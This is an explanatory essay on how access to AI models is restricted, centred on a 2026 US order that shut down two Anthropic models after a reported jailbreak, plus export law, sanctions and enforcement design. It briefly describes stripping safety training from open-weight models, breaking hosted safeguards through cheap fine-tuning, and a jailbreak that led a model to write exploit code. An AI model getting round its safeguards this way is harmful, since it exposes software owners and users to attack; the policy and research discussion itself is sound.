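# Restricting access to AI: cutting off service versus granular technical controls

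## What an access restriction is and where it can be enforced

An access restriction on AI is a rule about who may use an AI system, where, or for what. The rule may be a law, a contract clause, or a term that a company sets for its own product. Providers usually enforce these rules by cutting off service to an account, an organisation, a country or everyone. This can also cut off many people the rule doesn't cover. In June 2026, for example, a US order against foreign users led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. The alternative is to build narrower checks into the servers, files, devices and chips through which people use AI. Which checks are available depends mostly on who holds the model.

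### Hosted models and weights in the customer's hands

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often many billions) set during training. The weights make up a working model together with the architecture, which is the plan for combining those numbers. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights on its own servers, processes each user's request there, and sends back only the answer. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) writes that the weights of the leading US models never leave American territory, and that access to a capability crosses the border instead. Because every request goes through the provider, the provider can check who is making it, refuse it, record the exchange, and change its decision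 later.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose trained weights are available for third parties to download, run and adapt. Once third parties have the weights, they no longer depend on the provider, so the developer cannot cut off access or inspect requests as it could with a model run on its own servers. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed versions of open-weight models on consumer hardware.

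The developer can still train the model to refuse certain requests before releasing it, but this training is easy to undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers did so. One team removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had released openly, for under $200 of computing. Another needed roughly a hundred training examples to do much the same to the models it tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk after a release of weights as irreversible, which seems right because nobody can retrieve every copy of the file.

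Gomes objects that hosted models share the weakness. Many providers sell fine-tuning, which is further training of a hosted model on the customer's own examples, and researchers have used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to break the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Gomes is right about the attack, but a provider that notices it can delete the altered model, close the account or withdraw the fine-tuning service, while the developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things.

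In a middle case, the weights are stored encrypted on the customer's computer, and the provider releases the key only to a machine that meets its conditions. The customer then has the file but cannot use it freely. How well this works depends on hardware and on some cryptography discussed below.

### Where the restrictions come from

Among the sources of access restrictions, export control has the most elaborate law, which developed around things that people hand over. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the country. It also covers the "deemed export", which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A user of a hosted model receives only its answers, not its weights or source code.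 Reddie reports that it is still debated whether giving a foreign person access to such a model counts as a release of technology.

A recent US export restriction controls access to computing power instead of models. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in any of a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's alert, quotes that advice and doubts whether BIS has the statutory power for every part of the new rule. According to Morrison Foerster's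 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also formally deletes the only export classification written for AI model weights, which BIS had created in January 2025 and never enforced.

Sanctions forbid dealings with particular countries, companies or people, mostly regardless of the product. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that companies based in Iran, North Korea and Russia could not use Anthropic's commercial services because of what Anthropic called "legal, regulatory, and security risks". The legal risks presumably include violating sanctions, although the quoted phrase doesn't mention them.

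A contract binds only its parties, but it can be more specific about purpose than a statute usually is. Anthropic's dispute with the US military was over terms of this kind. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

A provider's policies apply to all its customers, and the provider can change them without new legislation. Anthropic already barred customers in certain countries, but found that firms from those countries were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) therefore extended the bar to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. The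 new rule fits its purpose better but is harder to enforce, because a network address can suggest which country a customer is in but can't be used to identify its shareholders.

### Three tests for a method of enforcement

The first test is whether a method is narrow. Let T be the set that the rule targets and B the set that the method actually blocks. Two fractions then measure the two ways of missing:

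- over-blocking = |B \ T| / |B|, the share of those blocked whom the rule did not target;
- under-blocking = |T \ B| / |T|, the share of the targets who still get through.

Vertical bars denote the number of members in a set, and B \ T means the members of B that are not in T. The members can be people, accounts or, for a rule about purpose, single requests, since the same person may ask one forbidden question and a hundred ordinary ones.

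A hypothetical provider has 10,000 accounts, 200 of which belong to companies it bans because they are controlled by a particular country. It could switch the model off for everyone, block network addresses in that country, or check ownership papers. Blocking addresses would stop 120 of the banned companies' accounts and 30 other accounts. Checking ownership papers would catch 95% of the banned companies' accounts and wrongly flag 1% of the rest.

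| Method | Accounts blocked | Targets among them | Over-blocking | Under-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off for everyone | 10,000 | 200 | 98% | 0% |
| Block addresses in the country | 150 | 120 | 20% | 40% |
| Examine ownership | 288 | 190 | 34% | 5% |

The ownership check looks very accurate, yet a third of the accounts it blocks belong to bystanders, because targets are rare. It blocks only 1% of the 9,800 innocent accounts, but that is still 98 accounts, compared with the 190 targets it catches. If only 20 of the 10,000 accounts were targets, the same check would block about 100 bystanders to catch 19 targets, and over-blocking would rise to 84%. Any check for a small group in a large population has this problem. The fractions also count a hospital and a dormant test account equally, and they don't show that the first method in the table blocks 9,800 bystanders while the third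 blocks 98, so the absolute numbers should appear beside them.

Both fractions depend on how the rule defines T, and that definition can be more complicated than it sounds. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents of the United States and people with "protected individual" status from the deemed-export rule. A provider that enforced the rule by blocking everyone with a foreign passport would over-block all of them.

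Under-blocking is the harder fraction to measure, because people who get round a rule tend not to report it. Gomes cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using AI tools their employer had prohibited. The survey figure covers only workplace bans and combines suspicion with evidence, so it can't be used as a rate for other kinds of restriction. It still makes zero under-blocking implausible for most rules that leave the service running.

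The second test is whether an outsider, such as a regulator or another government, can verify compliance without taking the provider's word for it. This matters because, as Reddie observes, rules about the use of AI turn private firms into gatekeepers, and those firms have commercial reasons to let customers in. A complete cutoff is fairly easy to verify, since anyone can send a request and see that no answer comes back, although this doesn't rule out use by the company's own staff. Narrow methods are harder to verify. If a provider claims to refuse only requests from a certain group, an outsider who isn't in the group can't tell whether it does, because the service works normally for them either way. The November 2026 chip rule gets around this problem with a legal presumption. According to WilmerHale, if a foreign data centre will not or cannot supply enough information to verify compliance,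 BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation. This puts pressure on companies to produce evidence but doesn't establish how they can make that evidence trustworthy.

The third test is whether a method is proportional, meaning the enforcer can tighten, loosen and reverse it in steps. If a provider with good controls suspects misuse, it could first refuse one kind of request, then limit how many requests an account may send, then suspend one team, and it could undo these steps if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Switching a model off for everyone is reversible but has only one step. Publishing a model's weights can't be reversed, so a developer who expects to want finer control later has to preserve that option before release.

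### Seven places to enforce a rule

A request to an AI model passes through a chain of equipment and records, and someone can apply a rule at several points along the way. The information available to them differs greatly from point to point.

1. At the account, the provider can see a name, a means of payment and any documents it has demanded, but not who is sitting at the keyboard.
2. At the request, the provider can see the text, any attached files, the network address and the model's answer, and has to guess the purpose.
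3. At the running machine, a checker can learn which software the machine loaded and with which settings.
4. At the weights file, the owner can see who asks for a copy or for the key to one, and nothing of what they later do with the model.
5. On the user's device, the device's maker or an employer's IT department can see which programs run there, including a model that never contacts a server.
6. At the chip, suitable hardware can report that it is working, how hard, and perhaps roughly where, though not what the question was.
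7. In the log, an auditor can see what the system recorded at the time, and only that.

Anthropic's handling of Fable 5, one of the two models in the June 2026 order, shows two of these in use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company monitored use of the model to detect and shut down successful attacks on its safeguards, which is a control at the request. It also kept a log, requiring 30-day retention of customer data so that it could study the attacks afterwards. The company conceded that retention had real drawbacks with customers, understandably, since a log that helps an investigator also holds the private questions of people who did nothing wrong.

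The provider of a hosted model controls the first four places and can keep the log. Once a developer has published the weights without encryption, it has no account, request or key left to check. The remaining places to enforce a restriction are the user's device and the chip, which other companies make and other people own. If the user rents computing power, the data centre can also check its customers, as the November 2026 rule requires.

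No single enforcement point covers every threat. Gomes compares five threats from open-weight models against four layers of governance (hardware, software, institutions and legal liability) and matches different threats to different measures, such as location checks on chips for sanctions evasion and metering of requests for covert large-scale use. These are proposals without a record of success, but the general point is safe enough, because checking a chip's location doesn't reveal who owns the company renting it, and checking who owns an account doesn't stop someone from running a copy of the weights on a private computer.

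### Hashes, signatures, keys and trusted hardware

At several of these places, an outsider can trust the enforcement only with the help of cryptography. The mathematics is complicated, but the ideas are simple.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file, computed with a public formula. The common formula SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to check whether they have the same software or the same weights, without sending each other the file. This method only identifies exact copies. Someone who alters one number in a stolen weights file gets a new hash but, for practical purposes, the same model.

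A digital signature shows who vouches for a message. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the message's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. A valid signature establishes that someone holding the private key signed exactly this message, though the message may still be false and the key may have been stolen.

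An encryption key is a secret number that scrambles data and, in the simplest systems, also restores it. An encrypted weights file is useless without the key, so the model's owner can distribute the large file and guard only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. But an ordinary processor has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, and at that moment the owner of the machine could copy them out of memory.

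The hardware industry's answer to this difficulty is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor whose memory the machine's own operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, credit TEEs with integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that the machine ran the program it is reported to have run, on the reported input. Confidentiality means that the program and its data stay hidden except for what the program releases. To make integrity useful to someone far away, the hardware signs a hash of the software it has loaded and sends them the result, a procedure called remote attestation.

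The words "not supposed to" matter in that definition, and Allen and colleagues attach "important provisos" to trusted computing. Even perfect hardware could not guarantee that the data a program receives is true. In their example, a program fetches a weather report from a particular website, and a trusted computer can guarantee that the report came from that site, but not that the report is correct. A nationality check inside a TEE has the same limit. The hardware can show that the check ran unaltered on the nationality in the account record, but a customer who lied about their nationality when opening the account will still pass.

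## How a cutoff works: the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A provider needs no special technology to withhold a hosted model. Each request to such a model includes the model's name and a credential that identifies the customer's account, usually a long secret string called an API key. The provider can cancel the credential, which cuts that customer off from every model, or stop answering requests for a particular model, which cuts everyone off from that model. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but left customers' accounts unchanged, so its other models kept working.

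A withdrawal also has to pass through resellers. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and other companies build them into their own products. GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to Copilot, its programming assistant, on launch day and suspended it there on the day of the shutdown, but kept Anthropic's older models available. A business may also own software that calls the model without its staff knowing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for such indirect connections, check whether a vendor could go on routing requests to a suspended model, and keep records of when access ended and which model replaced it.

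People who only chatted with the model can switch to another immediately, though they lose whatever the first did better. A company that built its product around a single model can lose more. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion, a US legal-technology company, called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform". That is a strong claim, since the model had been on sale for three days.

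### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic launched both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software weaknesses.

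The government already distrusted the way Anthropic ran Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One of these was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened export controls over this case. A source close to Anthropic replied that Anthropic had revoked the access without any such threat. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

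The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Anthropic says the technique led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call about something else to White House officials, who referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

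Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the "national security threat". Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m., less than five hours later.

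Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times ran its story as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required Anthropic to get an individual licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including the company's own foreign employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not say what the danger was.

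### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak. The administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused, by Sacks's account. Sacks said the administration turned to export controls reluctantly and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw. According to Axios, officials added that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway, and that it had dismissed Amazon's finding instead of pausing access while it investigated. They did not plan to treat rival models the same way because they believed no other model had reached Mythos's level.

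A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic said it had told the government about the launch beforehand and had received explicit approval. It also disputed how much the jailbreak mattered. In its later tests, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. It had warned at launch that it probably could not make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

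These accounts could both be right, because Sacks was mainly describing how Anthropic behaved when the government asked it to act, while Anthropic was mainly describing how little the jailbreak gave an attacker. A US official later told Axios that the government had run its own tests, and that the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, had found Anthropic's first repairs inadequate. If so, the government had a technical concern and was not merely punishing a company it disliked, but the official's account does not show that the concern justified a worldwide shutdown.

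Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, which she got from Anthropic. She thought the government had overreacted, because the researchers had gotten their results with requests that people ordinarily make when defending software.

On 14 June, a group of security leaders led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, published an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. An early version had 42 signatories, and SC Media later counted more than 100. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that they accepted that Mythos-class models can find vulnerabilities and write working exploits. They argued that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi, can do this too, so the order deprived defenders of their best tool while leaving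 attackers with many others. Many of the signatories use such models for security work every day, so they are well placed to judge what the alternatives can do. But if Moussouris was right, none of the other signatories had seen the evidence behind the order.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the underlying disagreement about what a government must show before it restricts a model. One side thinks the model should add materially to what an adversary can already do, while the other thinks a dangerous capability is enough, even if other models have it. Hoefer's best argument for the second view is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. This argument is stronger for published weights than for a hosted model, which the provider can still switch off later. It still applies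 somewhat to hosted models, because an attacker who has used one to find a flaw in a bank's software will still know about the flaw after the shutdown.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped Americans too

Lutnick did not require a licence for Americans using the models inside the United States. Anthropic says it cut them off because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

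The order covered both places and people. A provider can roughly enforce the part about places by blocking network addresses outside the country. The part about people depends on the legal term "foreign person", which, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, includes every individual who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. A visiting student in Boston and her American flatmate may use the same internet connection and the same kind of bank card, so the provider cannot tell from their requests which of them needs a licence.

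Business customers make this harder. A company may use one API key for a thousand employees, and Anthropic cannot see which of them typed a question. If the company bought its access through a cloud provider, Anthropic may not have a direct relationship with it. Enforcing the order narrowly would have required every firm along the chain to collect proof of status from its users and pass the result on.

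A fairly good check would not have been enough either. Suppose a million foreign persons in the United States had accounts, and a check recognised 99% of them. The other 10,000 would still have had access, and Anthropic might have faced penalties for supplying them. If it had blocked an American by mistake, it would have lost only some revenue and goodwill. A company with those incentives and a few hours to decide will probably block everyone.

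The government may have wanted the models shut down for everyone. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei rang Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. The claim comes from one unnamed official, but it fits Anthropic's account that the government demanded the removal of both models for everybody four hours before it sent a letter about foreigners. If the official is right, the government used nationality as the legal means to a general shutdown, and a perfect nationality check would have defeated that purpose while letting Anthropic obey the letter.

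### Whom the shutdown blocked

Whether the shutdown over-blocked therefore depends on whether its target was the people named in Lutnick's letter or the people able and willing to use the model for harm.

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the model had 200 million users, of whom 50 million were Americans or lawful residents using it inside the United States. The letter would then cover the other 150 million. Suppose also that 20,000 users would attempt a cyberattack, including 5,000 of the 50 million. The table compares the shutdown with a perfect check that blocks exactly the people the letter covered.

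| Method | Target | People blocked | Over-blocking | Under-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown for all | People the letter covered | 200 million | 25% | 0% |
| Perfect check | People the letter covered | 150 million | 0% | 0% |
| Shutdown for all | Would-be attackers | 200 million | 99.99% | 0% |
| Perfect check | Would-be attackers | 150 million | 99.99% | 25% |

Under the terms of the letter, the shutdown wrongly blocks one user in four, and a better citizenship check would fix that. But nearly everyone blocked by even a perfect check would be harmless, and American attackers would regain access, because citizenship is a poor predictor of who will misuse a model. If the concern was the jailbreak, a control on requests would have addressed it more directly than any citizenship check.

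The zeros in the table also make the shutdown look more effective than it was. They mean that no attacker could reach Fable 5, but according to Anthropic's tests, an attacker could have used many other models to get what Amazon's researchers obtained. The government could reply that future jailbreaks might release abilities that only Mythos-class models have. That is a reasonable concern, since Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a way to bypass the safeguards broadly, but Amazon's report did not demonstrate this risk.

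### Access by list, and the return

Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100, including large companies and government agencies.

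The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using each model, because Mythos 5 had a small number of known customers and Fable 5 was open to the public. The list also solved the problem that had led to both shutdowns. Anthropic could not tell a user's nationality, but it could tell which organisation held an account, and nationality no longer mattered within a listed organisation. But the government had to trust each organisation to control its own staff.

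A list leaves out everyone the government has not yet considered. Semafor reported that foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get access, and that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so even a listed organisation could not count on keeping the model. On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

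Fable 5's return took a few more days. As of 27 June, the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve it, although other agencies had already done so, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 30 June, after Anthropic had added a filter against the reported bypass, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. According to DW, he cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

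Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown, starting with Anthropic's own products. Customers of the three large clouds had to wait longer, though Anthropic promised to restore their access as quickly as possible. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated over access for its other partners.

### Is answering a question an export?

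Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which allows BIS to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for some transaction. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

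Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two authorities that Lutnick cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in China, Russia and certain other countries. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

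The first authority seems too narrow for the order because it concerns military-intelligence users, while the order also covers people such as a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person in every country. The second authority is broader, but it comes with an interagency and public-notice process, set out in § 4817(b)(2)(B). In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether his department had gone through that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

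Even with both authorities, Commerce can act only if there has been an export. Inside the United States, the deemed-export rule applies only to a release of technology or source code, which it treats as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Whether using Fable 5 involves such a release depends on what the user is said to have received. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

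The weights most clearly count as technology. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees, not ordinary customers. It might even deny access to some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

The answers do reach the customer. US export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and detailed instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This theory would justify controls on particular answers, but it fits the June order badly because Lutnick named two whole models, and almost none of their answers relate to weapons.

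The order depends on treating access itself as an export, and this is the claim with the weakest support. *Harvard Law Review* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access alone does not reveal it. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had also not treated the remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and would hardly have been needed if BIS already had that power.

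Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. If foreign users can rebuild some of Fable 5's ability by questioning it often enough, then access gives away part of the technology. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and other foreign laboratories of doing this, which would be awkward for it in court. *Harvard Law Review* replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answer a release. The analogy is good, but a court might treat systematic copying by well-funded laboratories as a more serious leak than occasional reverse engineering.

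Lawyers differed over the order as a whole. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". They may have differed partly because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the text and revealed that it relied on a military-intelligence provision.

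On 23 June Legion, which has employees in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington, asking it to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement. The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers and that the model and its answers were arguably "informational materials", which one of the main sanctions statutes protects. Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government lifted the controls, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The court therefore did not decide whether giving a foreign person access to a hosted model is an export.

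## Why all-or-nothing denial is a blunt sanction, and when it is still the right one

Even if a court had upheld the June order, switching the models off for everyone could have been a bad way to carry it out. Critics make half a dozen complaints about cutoffs, including the harm to bystanders and the damage done by mistakes. Some are much stronger than others, and some apply equally to narrower measures.

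### Bystanders, and the evidence from economic sanctions

Governments have faced a similar choice in trade for decades. They can impose comprehensive sanctions, which stop nearly all trade with a country, or targeted ones, which freeze the assets of named people, bar them from travelling, or stop trade in particular goods such as weapons. The United Nations turned to targeted sanctions largely because of Iraq, which it had put under an almost total embargo in 1990. A 1999 survey backed by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, suggested that child mortality had more than doubled in government-controlled parts of Iraq, and many people blamed the embargo.

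That survey was probably wrong. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing Views on Child Mortality and Economic Sanctions in Iraq*, concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated it, since later surveys found no major rise in child deaths during those years. The embargo still impoverished a great many Iraqis who had no say in what their government did, so the objection that sanctions harm bystanders holds even without the survey's famous figure. But that harm is hard to measure when the target of the sanction collects the data.

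Targeted sanctions have a modest record too. *Targeted Sanctions* (Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho, 2016) judged that about 10% of 63 episodes of UN targeted sanctions had coerced the target into changing its behaviour, and that just over a quarter had constrained it, for example by making weapons harder to buy. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) counted at least partial success in about a third of 204 cases of sanctions of all kinds. The two studies defined success differently, and governments may choose broad sanctions for different conflicts, so these rates don't show that broad sanctions work better. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) accepted only five of the 40 successes in an earlier edition of Hufbauer and Schott's work. *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (Drezner, 2011), a review of the whole debate, found that targeted sanctions do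 less humanitarian damage, but found no systematic evidence that they are better at changing a government's policy.

For AI, the results on constraint matter more than the results on coercion, because governments and providers mostly restrict access to keep an ability away from someone. Harming bystanders doesn't serve that goal. In a trade dispute, it might put pressure on a government if citizens blame their rulers for the shortages, but an American accountant who loses access to Fable 5 has no influence over a foreign hacker.

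The best reply is that a narrow rule often has broad effects. Banks refuse much lawful business with people connected to a sanctioned country because the fine for a mistake is much larger than the profit on a payment. Anthropic did much the same in June, when it cut off Americans whom the order did not cover. A fair comparison is therefore between a cutoff and the narrow rule as nervous companies would apply it, which may be much broader than the rule on paper.

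### Steps between nothing and everything

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), the economist George Stigler wrote that a thief who loses his hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand. Marginal deterrence, the extra discouragement a penalty gives against a worse offence compared with a lesser one, disappears when both carry the same penalty. If a provider closes accounts for any violation, a customer who has already broken a minor rule, perhaps by sharing a password, risks nothing more by using the account to copy the model's abilities into a rival model.

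This is a little too simple, because deterrence depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A provider can look much harder for cyberattacks than for shared passwords, which makes the worse offence riskier even though the account closes either way. Prosecutors can also seek a prison sentence for the cyberattack, but that threat is weak if the attacker lives in a country that won't extradite him.

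Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, proposed an "enforcement pyramid" for regulators. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion, which should resolve most cases. If the company doesn't comply, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. It moves back down when the company cooperates. They kept revocation in the pyramid because they thought persuasion would work better if everyone knew it was possible. On this view, cutting off access to AI is a good last step, but it is a mistake to make it the only one.

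AI providers have a few other options. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company may warn users, suspend their access or terminate it. When it launched Fable 5, it also tried a milder measure, downgrading certain requests from users without telling them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic changed course within two days and promised to tell people when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. Telling users makes sense for both deterrence and fairness, because users who don't know about a penalty can't change their behavior in response to it, or complain if they did nothing wrong.

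In 2025 Microsoft cut off some, but not all, of its services to a government customer. That August, The Guardian and two other outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit in Israel's defence ministry. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* quotes him saying they included "specific cloud storage and AI services". Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025).

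So Microsoft stopped the use it objected to, as far as it could identify that use, and left the rest of the ministry's computing alone. Critics thought this was too little. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) describes a letter in which several rights groups asked the company to suspend all business that contributed to serious abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies. A partial cutoff will usually attract demands for a wider one, because it shows that the company can act and leaves more it could do.

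Going up an enforcement pyramid also takes time. Gunningham and Grabosky (1998), in *Smart Regulation*, accept gradual escalation in general but think it unsuitable where there is a serious risk of catastrophic or irreversible damage. If a regulator begins with a friendly letter in such a case, the damage may happen before it can escalate. This is a good objection to always starting at the bottom, but it doesn't show that the middle steps are useless.

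### Threats that also hurt the company making them

Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that a regulator with only one drastic penalty will rarely dare to use it, and that once companies notice, the threat will stop working. A provider that threatens to cut off a big customer has the same problem, since it would lose the customer's money.

OpenAI made a threat of this kind in 2026, shortly after SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, bought Cursor, a popular programming tool that offered OpenAI's models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, announced that OpenAI intended to end the contract on 12 November and would give Cursor no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service, because Musk had admitted under oath that another of his companies, xAI, had violated them.

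OpenAI didn't go through with the cutoff. It extended Cursor's access on 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, now called Grok Build, offers the entire GPT-6 family. That includes Astra, the model OpenAI had singled out in August when it explained why it had to be careful.

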